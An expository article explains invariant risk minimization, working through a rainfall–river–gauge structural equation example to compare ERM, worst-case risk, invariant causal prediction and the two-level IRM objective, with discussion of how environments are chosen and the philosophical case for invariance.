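# Invariant risk minimization: the two-level objective, its causal motivation and the linear theorem on environments

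## Prediction across environments and the example used throughout

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a principle for training predictors on data from several sources so that they keep working when the source changes. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), drawing on older work about causation. In IRM, a function first maps the input to a representation, and the final classifier uses only that representation. The representation must be one on which the same classifier is the best possible in every source. The predictor should then ignore relationships whose strength varies between sources, and the relationships it still uses should be close to a causal account of the target. Whether that happens depends on how many sources there are and how they differ.

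The failure that motivates invariant risk minimization is easy to produce. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. It tagged a cow on an alpine pasture as "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For two photographs of cows by the sea, it returned tags such as "water" and "beach", and "cow" was not among the top five for either.

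They also measured the effect on wildlife. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten camera traps (cameras that fire when something warm or moving passes) and tested it on other days at the same ten sites, then at nine new sites in the same region. The error rate rose from 19.06% at the original sites to 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered these rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at the new sites was still more than twice as high, so the background can't be the whole explanation. The problem persists in newer models. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 15 vision-language models were at least 30 percentage points less accurate on pictures with a misleading cue than on ordinary ones.

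### Risk, environments and the worst case

An environment is a condition under which someone collects data, with its own joint distribution of the input X and the target Y. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, list subpopulations, experimental conditions and time periods as examples; a camera site is another. The letter e indexes environments. A predictor f turns X into a guess at Y, and a loss function puts a number on how bad the guess is. The risk of f in environment e is its expected loss there:

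R^e(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)], with X and Y drawn from environment e.

Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the default way of training, pools the training data from all environments and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on the pool. This is sound when future data come from the same distribution as the pool, but the photo of the cow on the beach comes from a different one.

IRM therefore distinguishes two sets of environments. The training environments, E_tr, are the ones with data. The set E_all contains every environment considered possible, seen or unseen, including hypothetical ones (Arjovsky and colleagues are willing to include a world in which someone has switched off the Sun). The quantity they want to make small is the worst-case risk,

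R^OOD(f) = the largest R^e(f) over all e in E_all,

where OOD stands for "out of distribution". Nobody can compute it from data, since most of E_all never shows up in any dataset. So the practical question is what a handful of training environments can reveal about the rest.

### What pooling throws away

Arjovsky and colleagues use a thought experiment in which a network must tell cows from camels. In one country, 80% of the cow pictures show green pasture; in a second country, 90% do. Most camels stand on sand. A network trained on all the pictures together can classify most of them correctly by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails on a cow on a beach.

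With equally many cow pictures from each country, 85% of the cow pictures in the pool show grass. Two countries with 85% each would give the same figure, so nobody can tell the two cases apart from the pool alone. Yet the gap between 80% in one country and 90% in the other is the evidence that grass is a spurious feature, one whose statistical relation to the target changes between environments. Practitioners often destroy this evidence on purpose by shuffling their data. The handwritten digits in the NIST collection came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of the MNIST dataset shuffled them so that the training and test sets would hold similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the test easier to pass, but it also removes any record of what was stable from writer to writer.

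One might hope that a clever enough method could recover the split. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that it can't without further assumptions or side information. Their counterexample has a binary label and two binary cues, which one can read as shape and background. In the pool, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and background 85% of the time. Here are two ways to get there from two equally large environments:

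- Shape agrees 75% of the time in both environments, and background agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.
- Background agrees 85% of the time in both, and shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

Shape is the stable cue in the first case, and background is the stable cue in the second. The pooled data have the same joint distribution of label, shape and background in both cases. A method given only the pooled data must therefore return the same answer for both, which is wrong for at least one. Someone who knows which environment each example came from can tell the cases apart by comparing the agreement rates across environments. Lin and colleagues show that for any pooled distribution of this kind, another process generates the same distribution with different stable features.

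### Example 1

Pictures are hard to calculate with, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a three-variable model, their Example 1, which is small enough to solve by hand.

It is a structural equation model: a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and some independent noise. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes such a model as a sequence of assignments, which makes it a recipe for generating data as well as a description of their distribution. The direct causes of a variable are its parents. In Example 1 all noise is Gaussian with mean zero, and the equations are

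- X1 = noise of variance s
- Y = X1 + noise of variance s
- X2 = Y + noise of variance 1

Y has one parent, X1, and X2 is an effect of Y. For example, X1 could be rainfall, Y the level of a river and X2 the reading of a gauge in the river, each expressed as a deviation from its average. The task is to predict Y from X1 and X2 with a linear rule and squared loss.

An intervention replaces one or more of the equations, and each intervention produces a new environment. The two training environments have s = 10 and s = 20, which represent a catchment with calmer weather and one with wilder weather. The set E_all is far larger. It allows any change to the equations for X1 and X2, and any noise variance in Y up to some fixed maximum, provided Y keeps the same mean given its parents. Arjovsky and colleagues call such interventions valid. E_all includes, for example, a gauge jammed at one million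 and a gauge with its wires crossed, for which X2 = −Y + noise.

There are three obvious regressions to run. The covariance of X2 and Y is 2s and the variance of X2 is 2s + 1, so regressing on X2 alone gives the slope 2s/(2s + 1). Regressing on both variables gives 1/(s + 1) for X1 and s/(s + 1) for X2. In numbers:

| Inputs | Coefficients at s = 10 | Coefficients at s = 20 | Risk at s = 10 | Risk at s = 20 |
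|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| X2 | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 | 0.952 |

(The risks in the last two rows equal the coefficients on X2. That is an accident of giving the noise in X2 a variance of 1.)

Only the regression on X1 has the same coefficient in both environments, but it is by far the worst predictor of the three. Rainfall leaves the other influences on the river unexplained, and these have variance 10 or 20, while the gauge's error has a variance of about 1. The other coefficients shift by only a few hundredths between environments, and an analyst who wanted low error and had no reason to distrust the gauge would probably ignore the shift.

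### The rule that ERM picks

Pool the two environments in equal parts and write the linear rule as aX1 + bX2. Call the noise in Y N and the noise in X2 M. Substituting the equations, the prediction error is

(1 − a − b)X1 + (1 − b)N − bM.

The three terms are independent, so the risk in an environment is

s(1 − a − b)² + s(1 − b)² + b².

The training risks at s = 10 and s = 20 sum to 30(1 − a − b)² + 30(1 − b)² + 2b². Setting a = 1 − b makes the first term zero. Minimizing the other two gives 60(1 − b) = 4b, so b = 0.9375 and a = 0.0625. ERM therefore puts fifteen times as much weight on the gauge as on the rain. Its summed training risk is 1.875, compared with 30 for the rule Y = X1.

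In a new environment with s = 10 and the sign of Y's effect on X2 reversed, so that X2 = −Y + M, the error of a linear rule is (1 − a + b)X1 + (1 + b)N − bM. With the ERM coefficients, the risk is 10 × 1.875² + 10 × 1.9375² + 0.9375², about 73.6. The rule Y = X1 has risk 10, just as it did in training. Always predicting zero would have risk 20, so the ERM rule does much worse here than a rule that ignores both inputs.

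The ERM rule also does badly under milder changes than a reversed sign. If X2 keeps its variance but loses its connection to the other variables, the rule has risk 37.2 at s = 10. Aubin, Słowik and colleagues ran this kind of test in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021), which shares three authors with the original paper. They used a simulated version of Example 1 with five causes and five effects, trained on three environments, and then shuffled the effects across the test examples. In the quietest environment, ERM had a squared error of 1.62, against 0.05 for a predictor trained to ignore the effects. In the noisiest environment, the errors were 24.22 and 19.93, respectively.

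When the gauge is jammed, the risk of any rule with b ≠ 0 grows without bound as the stuck reading grows. The risk of any rule with a ≠ 1 also grows without bound as X1 becomes large. Y = X1 is therefore the only linear rule with a finite worst-case risk, which equals the maximum noise variance allowed for Y. Arjovsky and colleagues state this for predictors in general, which is slightly too strong, because adding a bounded function of X2 to the rule keeps the worst-case risk finite, though higher.

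The preference for Y = X1 depends on whether one expects to face the full range of environments in E_all. If the gauge keeps working, ERM is the better choice by a wide margin. At s = 15, with the equation for X2 unchanged, its risk is 0.94 and the risk of Y = X1 is 15. ERM has the lower risk at every s above about 0.88. Below that, the noise in the gauge matters more than the noise in the river, and at s = 0.1 the ERM rule has nearly nine times the risk of Y = X1. Someone who is sure that X2 will go on tracking Y has no use for invariance, because the argument for Y = X1 concerns environments where one can't be sure of that.

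### Why minimizing the largest training risk does not help

The goal is a low worst-case risk, but minimizing the larger of the two training risks amounts to ERM with the environments reweighted. Proposition 2 of the 2019 paper shows that, under standard regularity conditions, the solution is a stationary point of a weighted sum of the training risks, with non-negative weights. In Example 1, no reweighting brings the coefficient on X2 below 0.909.

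The proof uses the fact that minimizing the largest risk is the same as minimizing a number M subject to R^e(f) ≤ M for every training environment. The Lagrange multipliers of these constraints are the weights. In Example 1, the same calculation as in the last section gives m/(m + 1) as the best coefficient on X2, where m is the weighted average of s. Since m must lie between 10 and 20 (it is 15 for plain ERM), the coefficient lies between 0.909 and 0.952.

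Minimizing the largest risk gives a rule at one end of that range. For any linear rule, the risk is at least as large at s = 20 as at s = 10, so the second environment gets all the weight and the coefficient on X2 is 0.952, higher than under ERM. Freni and colleagues warn more generally that, with squared error, the environment with the noisiest target can dominate. A common remedy is to subtract a baseline from each risk before taking the maximum. If the baseline is the variance of Y, all the weight moves to s = 10 and the coefficient becomes 0.909, so the prediction still relies mostly on the gauge.

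Freni and colleagues also prove that a predictor's largest training risk equals its largest risk over all mixtures of the training distributions. The method's guarantee therefore covers those mixtures, but not an environment with crossed wires, which is not a mixture of two environments in which the gauge works.

Arjovsky and colleagues conclude that ERM and its robust variant "would never discover the desired invariance". That is right for these two training environments, but it does not follow from Proposition 2 alone, because a weighted sum of risks can have its minimum at the invariant rule if the environments are different enough. If the training data came from one environment with X2 = Y + noise and one with X2 = −Y + noise, both at s = 10, the summed risk would be 20(1 − a)² + 42b² + 20, which has its minimum at a = 1 and b = 0. Plain ERM would then find Y = X1, and so would minimizing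 the larger risk. The ordinary case is harder because the spurious feature helps in every training environment and only the degree varies. With s = 10 and s = 20, the evidence against X2 is the change in its coefficient from 0.909 to 0.952, and an objective that only adds up or compares risks has no term for that change.

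## Choosing environments that leave the causal mechanism intact

In Example 1, rainfall has a coefficient of 1 in both training environments, while the coefficients of the rules that use the gauge change. This pattern depends on which equations differ between the two environments. With a badly chosen pair, the gauge looks stable and rainfall looks spurious, even though the river is the same. A causal argument explains what separates a good pair from a bad one.

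Each equation in a structural equation model is the mechanism of one variable, and an intervention can replace some mechanisms and leave the others unchanged. If it leaves the mechanism of Y unchanged, the mean of Y given its parents also stays the same. In Example 1 this mean is X1. Someone can jam or miswire the gauge, and the weather can become more or less variable, but a given amount of rain still produces the same average river level.

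Relations between Y and its effects are not protected in this way. Crossing the wires changes them, but they can also change when nobody touches the gauge. The slope for predicting Y from X2 alone rose from 0.952 in the calm catchment to 0.976 in the wild one, although the equation for X2 is the same in both. The slope rose because more of the variation in the wild catchment's readings comes from the river and less from the gauge's own error.

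### Autonomy, and prediction in two directions

This argument relies on autonomy, which means that when an intervention replaces one structural equation, the others do not change. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, cite Trygve Haavelmo's *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944) and John Aldrich's *Autonomy* (1989) for the term. Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, give an example from economics. In 1994, David Card and Alan Krueger compared New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with Pennsylvania, which had not. The two states are two environments, and the comparison is informative only if wages affect employment in the same way in both.

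Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012). They call prediction causal when the input is a cause of the target and anticausal when the input is an effect of it. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) writes the two cases as equations. In causal learning, Y is a function of X and noise, while in anticausal learning, Y is pure noise and X is a function of Y and more noise. Example 1 has one input of each kind.

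Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism from cause to effect contains no information about the distribution of the cause, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. In gene splicing, for example, they note that the basic machinery may be the same across species even though the genomes differ. Under this assumption, if X is the cause, P(Y|X) should stay the same when P(X) changes. If X is the effect, P(Y|X) depends on both P(X|Y) and P(Y), so it shifts whenever P(Y) shifts, as the gauge's slope did.

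The assumption has a testable consequence. Semi-supervised learning adds unlabeled inputs to the training data, which helps only if the distribution of X carries information about P(Y|X). It should therefore help in anticausal problems and not in causal ones. To check this, Schölkopf and colleagues sorted published benchmark results by causal direction. They judged seven of 31 regression datasets anticausal, and the unlabeled data reduced the error in all seven (p = 0.0156, the lowest value a two-sided signed-rank test can give with seven datasets). In the nine they judged causal, the unlabeled data usually helped little (p = 0.65). *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) mentions similar results in language processing.

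This is only modest support, because the datasets are few, the sorting relied on the researchers' judgment, and the test concerns shared information within one distribution. The test doesn't show that any particular mechanism stays the same when the environment changes. Evidence for that has to come from knowledge of the system or from comparing environments.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues reasoned that if the parents of Y always give a stable regression, one can look for stable regressions and use them to find the parents. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), has two steps.

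1. For each subset of the input variables, including the empty one, regress Y on the subset. Test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the residuals are the same in every environment.
2. Take all subsets that pass, and report only the variables that appear in every one of them.

The second step is there because more than one subset can pass. Suppose that the noise in the river level has variance 10 in both environments, and only the variance of rainfall rises from 10 to 20. The four possible subsets then give:

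| Subset | Coefficients, first environment | Coefficients, second environment | Residual variances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20 and 30 | Fails |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 10 and 10 | Passes |
| X2 | 0.952 | 0.968 | 0.952 and 0.968 | Fails |
| X1 and X2 | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.909 and 0.909 | Passes |

The two subsets that pass have only X1 in common, so ICP correctly identifies rainfall as the cause. These results assume unlimited data. Distinguishing 0.952 from 0.968 takes on the order of a thousand observations per environment. With fewer, the subset containing only X2 would probably pass too. The passing subsets would then have no variable in common, and ICP would identify no cause.

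This caution gives ICP its guarantee. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95% every variable that ICP reports is a true cause. This is because whenever the set of true causes passes its own test, the intersection can't contain anything outside that set, however many other subsets pass or fail. Peters and colleagues simulated 100 kinds of linear system and found that ICP kept its rate of false selections at 5% or below, while the rates of the other methods reached 40% and more. ICP was less successful at finding the complete set of causes. It did best at this in 23 of the 100 settings, compared with 54 for a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise.

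Arjovsky and colleagues took over the idea of comparing environments but departed from ICP on three points.

Machine learning inputs are often not causal variables. ICP selects a subset of the observed variables and assumes that a meaningful causal graph connects them. In a photograph the observed variables are pixels, and pixels don't cause one another. The causal relations hold between the things in front of the camera. No fixed subset of pixels corresponds to the shape of a cow, because the cow can be anywhere in the picture. IRM therefore learns a function of the whole input.

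The search also takes too much computation, because p variables have 2^p subsets. When Peters and colleagues applied ICP to the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, they made the search feasible by first picking ten candidate causes for each gene and then trying only subsets of up to three, which left 176 subsets per gene. A 28-by-28-pixel MNIST image has 784 inputs, and therefore about 10^236 subsets.

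The third departure concerns the residuals. In the original Example 1, the noise in Y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The regression on X1 has the right coefficient in both, but it fails ICP's test because the variance of its residuals differs. The other three subsets also fail, so ICP reports no causes. This result isn't wrong, but it doesn't help someone who wants a predictor. Changing the noise level doesn't change the best prediction from X1, so Arjovsky and colleagues require only that the means match.

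Peters and colleagues describe a variant that tolerates interventions on Y in a limited number of environments. With two environments this doesn't help, because setting one aside leaves a single environment, in which every subset passes. IRM's weaker requirement handles this case easily, but it also accepts rules whose residual spread differs between environments, so the data can rule out fewer candidates.

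### Which interventions are valid

Arjovsky and colleagues set three conditions for a valid intervention, and Example 1 shows what each one excludes.

**The causal graph stays acyclic.** Suppose that the authorities seed clouds when the gauge reads low and suppress rain when it reads high, so that X1 = U − X2, where U is the weather's own contribution and has variance 10. Rainfall now depends on the gauge, the gauge on the river, and the river on rainfall. With s = 10 for the noise in Y, solving the three equations together gives a slope of about 0.05 for Y on X1, instead of 1. The mechanism of Y is still Y = X1 + noise, but the noise now affects X1 through the loop. ICP is a little more permissive, since Peters and colleagues allow some feedback among the other variables as long as no loop passes through Y.

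**The mean of Y given its parents stays the same.** The jammed gauge and the crossed wires meet this condition. A dam that lowers the river by a fixed amount (Y = X1 − 5 + noise) violates it, as does an embankment that halves the effect of rain (Y = 0.5X1 + noise).

**The variance of Y given its parents stays within a finite range.** The training environments, with variances 10 and 20, satisfy this if the upper limit is at least 20. Without a limit, every rule, including Y = X1, would have infinite worst-case risk, so we couldn't use that risk to compare rules. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the condition is unnecessary if the worst-case risk is measured against a baseline for each environment.

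Both training environments are valid, although they change the equation for Y as well as the one for X1. Authors differ on which changes they allow. ICP, in its basic form, forbids any change to the noise in Y. Montagna and Locatello keep every mechanism fixed, not only that of Y, and let only the noise distributions vary. Their principle excludes the crossed wires, but it allows the mean of the noise in Y to change, which IRM forbids.

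The second condition refers to all the parents of Y, some of which may be unmeasured. Suppose the river also depends on snowmelt H, so that Y = X1 + H + noise, and average snowmelt is 0 in one environment and 5 in the other. The mechanism of Y is intact in both. But the mean of Y given rainfall alone is X1 in one and X1 + 5 in the other, so if only X1 and X2 are measured, the regression of Y on rainfall is unstable because its intercept changes. Peters and colleagues therefore rule out interventions on a hidden common cause as well as on the target.

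### Ways to choose the wrong environments

Splitting a single dataset at random gives two environments with the same distribution, so every regression has the same coefficients in both, apart from sampling error. At s = 10, the rule with coefficients of 0.091 on rainfall and 0.909 on the gauge is stable and has the lowest risk. A search for the best stable rule therefore returns the same rule as ERM, while ICP returns no variables because the empty subset passes its test.

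Environments can also differ without exposing the spurious feature. In the table above, only the variance of rainfall changes, and the rule that uses both inputs is stable with a risk of 0.909, as is Y = X1 with a risk of 10. ICP correctly excludes the gauge because it keeps only the inputs that both rules use. IRM selects the stable rule with the lowest risk, so it would keep the gauge. In the original Example 1, the combined rule drifts because the noise of Y changes. An intervention on the gauge itself would also expose the spurious feature.

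Splitting the data on an effect of the target Y is worse than splitting it at random, because a random split is merely useless while this one is misleading. For example, the river data at s = 10 could be split by putting records with a positive gauge reading in one environment and those with a negative reading in the other.

Write N for the noise in Y and M for the noise in X2, and fix X1 = x. The gauge then reads x + N + M, so a positive reading means that N + M exceeded −x. Knowing this raises the expected value of N, and the mean of Y becomes

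E[Y | X1 = x, X2 > 0] = x + (s/√(s + 1)) · φ(a)/Φ(a), with a = x/√(s + 1),

where φ and Φ are the density and the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For negative readings, the added term is −(s/√(s + 1)) · φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)). In numbers:

| Rainfall | Mean level, all records | Mean level, X2 > 0 | Mean level, X2 < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.41 | −2.41 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.41 | −0.86 |

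A linear regression of Y on X1 gives 0.565X1 + 2.50 in one environment and 0.565X1 − 2.50 in the other, and the slope is wrong in both.

The regressions that use the gauge are the same in both environments. Once X2 is known, its sign adds no information, so the mean of Y given X2 is always 0.952X2, and the mean given both inputs is always 0.091X1 + 0.909X2. The subsets that pass the ICP test are therefore X2 alone and X1 with X2. Their intersection is X2, so ICP would name the gauge as the cause of the river level. Its 95% guarantee doesn't apply, because the split violates the assumption that the true causes give a stable regression. An analyst who looked only at these regressions would not detect the problem.

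Schölkopf and colleagues credit Amos Storkey (2009) with a general account of this. Selecting data by the value of an effect of E can change both the distribution of E's cause C and the relation between C and E. In practice, this selection may be hard to recognize. For example, a river authority that files its records under "flood alerts" and "normal operation" has split them by gauge reading.

Peters and colleagues show that the data can safely be split by any variable other than Y or a descendant of Y (a variable that Y affects directly or indirectly), because the distribution of Y given all its parents is then the same in every part. A variable whose value was settled before Y qualifies. Season is a good candidate in the river example because it precedes the rain and plausibly changes how variable the rain is. Merging two valid environments is also safe, but it loses the contrast between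 them. Peters and colleagues describe a trade-off in which finer environments can rule out more wrong answers, while coarser ones have more data for each test.

**Interventions on the target.** Suppose the second environment has the embankment that halves the effect of rain, and s = 10 in both environments. The coefficient of Y on X1 alone is 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. In the regression on both inputs, the coefficient on rainfall falls from 0.091 to 0.045, while the coefficient on the gauge stays at 0.909. Stability across environments now favors the gauge over rainfall, even though rainfall is the cause. This is reasonable if the goal is only prediction, because the gauge measures the river directly and is therefore the better guide when the river's response to rain changes.

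Interventions that change the mechanism of Y are easy to avoid when someone has recorded them. Each strain in the yeast data had one known gene deleted, so when Peters and colleagues searched for the causes of a gene's expression, they left out the strain that lacked that gene. When the environments are hospitals, countries or years, nobody keeps such a record, so deciding whether the mechanism of Y is the same in all of them requires judgment about the subject matter.

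### Whether a label is a cause or an effect

That judgment is harder in image classification, because people disagree about whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. Schölkopf and colleagues use handwritten digits as their example of anticausal prediction. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention causes the hand movement that produces the image, so the label causes the pixels.

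Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two graduate students, Irma and Eric. Irma reports the anticausal view, in which the label causes the picture. Eric replies that most supervised learning predicts human annotations, and annotators produce their labels by looking at the pixels, so the picture causes the label. Projects also tend to use several annotators per picture to make the labels nearly deterministic. If the annotators follow the same practice in every environment, P(Y|X) is the same in all of them.

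The two views lead to different predictions when the mix of classes changes. Suppose a shape feature agrees with the label 75% of the time, whatever the label, and half of the pictures show cows. A cow-like shape then means a cow with probability 0.75. In a region where 90% of the pictures show cows, that probability rises to 0.675/0.7, or about 0.96, by Bayes' rule if the animal produces the shape, but it stays at 0.75 if the label is an annotator's response to the shape.

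When the mix of classes is fixed, the data may not show whether the features cause the label Y or Y causes the features. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes a model in which Y has a fixed probability and produces some features in a fixed way. The log-odds of Y are then a fixed linear function of those features, and the paper notes that the features can equally well be read as the cause. So an effect of Y can have a perfectly stable relation to Y if nothing disturbs that relation, which is one reason to doubt that invariance alone identifies the parents of Y.

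Eric's view is convincing for datasets where people labeled the photographs after they were taken, but it weakens the case for IRM in its best-known application. Annotators in any country would call a cow on a beach a cow. On this view, P(label | picture) never shifted, and the network fails because it was trained on too few such pictures and learned a simple rule about landscapes. Irma also concludes in the dialogue that ERM has a good chance of succeeding if labeling is causal. She and Eric then list what could still go wrong, such as environments whose inputs don't overlap and a shortage of data.

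Irma also points out that some labels don't come from the input. For example, the input could be an X-ray and the target the result of a biopsy on the same patient, where the tumor causes both. Another example is self-supervised learning, where a model predicts one part of the input from another. She expects invariance to be more useful in such problems, because the conditional distribution may well change between environments.

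The definition of a valid intervention fits this advice awkwardly. In a purely anticausal problem Y has no parents, so the second condition says that the overall mean of Y must not change, and two hospitals with different cancer rates would not qualify as environments. Colored MNIST, the benchmark in "Invariant Risk Minimization", avoids this difficulty. The label is derived from the digit, flipped in 25% of cases, and then used to choose the color. The digit is therefore a cause of the label and the color is an effect, as with rainfall and the gauge.

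### The philosophical case for invariance

So far invariance has been a consequence of causal structure, but some philosophers make it part of what causation is. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), quoted by Lopez-Paz in *Against All Likelihood* (2026), James Woodward says that a generalization describes a causal relationship if and only if it is invariant under some appropriate set of interventions. An intervention on X, in this sense, changes X in a way that can affect Y only through X. This matters in practice because a relationship that survives such interventions can be used for control. For example, forcing the gauge to read ten units higher does not raise the river, whereas ten more units of rain raise it by ten units on average.

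Invariance also applies where causal graphs are hard to draw. Arjovsky and colleagues mention the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which holds across experimental conditions although it is unclear which of its quantities causes which. They take this to support treating invariance as the basic notion. But the example also counts against that view, because a law can be invariant without indicating the direction of causation.

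Woodward's criterion is stricter than what IRM can check, because it concerns interventions on the supposed cause, while a dataset contains only the environments someone happened to record. The rule that weights rainfall by 0.091 and the gauge by 0.909 was stable when only the variance of rainfall changed, but it would have failed if anyone had intervened on the gauge. Woodward says that a claim of invariance is incomplete without the changes under which it holds, and the set E_all specifies such changes.

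Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, applies the idea to truth in general. If a training corpus repeats often enough that the capital of France is Berlin, a language model trained to maximize likelihood will assign the statement a high probability. We would believe it only if it came independently from newspapers, encyclopedias and teachers. He builds on Robert Nozick's *Invariances* (2001), which defines an objective fact as one invariant under all admissible transformations. He treats IRM as a mathematical version of this definition, with environments as the transformations.

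The difficulty is deciding which transformations are "admissible". An analyst who admits the split by the sign of X2 will conclude that the gauge reveals something objective about the river and that rainfall does not. Rejecting the split requires already knowing that the gauge responds to the river. Nozick accepts that nobody can know the admissible transformations in advance, and he describes science as a process in which scientists use what they know of the facts to correct what they know of the transformations, and vice versa. Lopez-Paz also quotes Federica Russo, who wrote in 2014 that invariance tests in social science have no "golden recipe" for choosing environments.

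Lopez-Paz concedes that evidence that IRM improves on ERM has been limited, and he suggests looking for invariance in the answers of language models instead. The model would generate several perspectives on a question, answer from each, and keep what the answers share. The choice of environments is a problem here too, because all the perspectives come from one model trained on one corpus, so an error that runs through the whole corpus can appear in every answer. Lopez-Paz says that catching such errors would require environments from outside the model, such as other models, retrieved documents or experiments.

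## Writing the two-level objective

After choosing the environments, the analyst writes the problem as minimizing the training risk under the constraint that one classifier be the best in every training environment.

Arjovsky and colleagues start with the constraint. A representation Φ elicits an invariant predictor w∘Φ (apply Φ to the input, then w to the result) across a set of environments if the single classifier w has the lowest possible risk on Φ in each of them. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, write this as a list of inequalities:

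R^e(w∘Φ) ≤ R^e(w′∘Φ), for every alternative classifier w′ and every training environment e.

The full program is then:

- minimize, over Φ and w, the sum of R^e(w∘Φ) over all e in E_tr,
- subject to: w minimizes R^e(w′∘Φ) over all w′, in each e in E_tr separately.

The program has two levels because its constraint contains minimizations. The inner level fixes Φ and finds the best classifiers on Φ for each environment, using only that environment's data. The pair (Φ, w) is feasible if w is one of the best classifiers in every environment. If no such w exists, Φ is excluded, however low its risk. The outer level selects the feasible pair with the lowest training risk summed over environments.

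The inner level compares w only with other classifiers on the same Φ. Using the gauge as well as rainfall would lower the risk, but this doesn't make X1 infeasible, because the alternatives w′ also use only X1. The constraint doesn't require equal risks either, so the rule Y = X1 can satisfy it even though its risk is twice as high in the wild catchment (s = 20) as in the calm one (s = 10).

### How this differs from fitting one classifier to the pool

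ERM also produces one classifier for all environments, but the constraint is stricter. It requires the derivative of the risk with respect to w to be zero in each environment, which no w achieves for most Φ, whereas a pooled fit only requires the derivatives to sum to zero, which is possible for any Φ. For Φ = X1 + X2, the best slope on the pooled data is 0.592, where the derivative is 0.39 in the calm catchment and −0.39 in the wild one. These sum to zero, but a smaller slope would reduce the risk in the calm catchment and a larger slope would reduce it in the wild one.

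The program needs both the constraint and the risk term. Without the constraint, it is ERM, which relies mostly on the gauge. If the constraint were the only requirement, useless representations would do as well as any other. Suppose Φ maps every input to zero. Every linear classifier then predicts zero, so all of them tie for best in every environment and the predictor satisfies the constraint. Arjovsky and colleagues rely on the risk term to rule it out.

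### The feasible set of Example 1

For linear representations, we can solve Example 1 completely. Apart from scaling, a one-dimensional linear Φ is either X2 alone or X1 + cX2 for some number c. With N for the noise in Y and M for the noise in X2, as before,

X1 + cX2 = (1 + c)X1 + cN + cM.

Its covariance with Y is s(1 + 2c) and its variance is s(1 + 2c + 2c²) + c². The best slope for predicting Y is therefore

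s(1 + 2c) / (s(1 + 2c + 2c²) + c²).

The only feasible values are c = 0 and c = −1/2, because the slope changes with s for any other c. At c = 0, the lone c² in the denominator is zero, so s cancels. At c = −1/2, the slope is zero for every s because 1 + 2c = 0.

| Representation | Best classifier at s = 10 | Best classifier at s = 20 | Feasible | Summed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 30 |
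| 2X1 − X2 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 60 |
| Constant zero | any | any | Yes | 60 |
| X2 | 0.952 | 0.976 | No | – |
| X1 + X2 | 0.588 | 0.594 | No | – |
| X1 and X2 | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | No | – |

The second row is the case c = −1/2 multiplied by 2, which gives 2X1 − X2 = X1 − N − M. This shares X1 with Y, which raises its covariance with Y by s, and contains N with the opposite sign, which lowers the covariance by s. The two cancel, so the best slope is zero in both environments. This happens only because rainfall and the river noise have the same variance in each environment of Example 1.

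The feasible representations therefore give only two predictors, Y = X1 and the constant zero. Their summed training risks are 30 and 60, so the solution is X1 with w = 1. Its summed risk is about 28 higher than ERM's.

### Feasible linear rules lie on ellipses

The calculation above went through the representations one family at a time. Arjovsky and colleagues also give a test that applies directly to the finished rule. Let Φ be a matrix and w a vector of weights, so that the predictor is the vector v = Φᵀw, with one coefficient per input. Theorem 4 of their paper states that, when the risks are convex and differentiable, v is a linear invariant predictor exactly when

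v · ∇R^e(v) = 0 in every environment e.

Here ∇R^e(v) is the gradient, the vector of derivatives of the risk with respect to the coefficients. The product v · ∇R^e(v) is the rate at which the risk changes when the whole rule is multiplied by a factor slightly above 1. The condition means that scaling all predictions slightly up or down would not lower the risk in any environment.

The proof uses the chain rule, which gives Φ∇R^e(v) as the derivative of the risk with respect to w. If w is optimal in environment e, this derivative is zero, and multiplying it by w gives v · ∇R^e(v) = 0. Conversely, suppose the condition holds. Let Φ be the matrix whose only row is v, and let w = 1. The derivative with respect to w is then v · ∇R^e(v) = 0, so w = 1 is a minimum because the risk is convex.

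In Example 1, write v = (a, b) for the rule aX1 + bX2. The condition becomes one quadratic equation per environment:

- 10a² + 20ab + 21b² − 10a − 20b = 0 for s = 10
- 20a² + 40ab + 41b² − 20a − 40b = 0 for s = 20

Each equation describes an ellipse in the plane of a and b. Both ellipses pass through the origin, and each passes through its own environment's regression on both inputs, which is (0.091, 0.909) for the first and (0.048, 0.952) for the second. A line through the origin represents a one-dimensional Φ. The line for 2X1 − X2 touches both ellipses only at the origin. Every other line meets each ellipse at one further point, which is that environment's best rule on Φ. So Φ is feasible with a nonzero slope only if that point is the same for both ellipses.

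Subtracting the second equation from twice the first leaves b² = 0, and putting b = 0 back into either equation gives a = 0 or a = 1. The ellipses therefore meet only at (0, 0) and (1, 0), where the ellipse for s = 10 touches the one for s = 20 from the inside.

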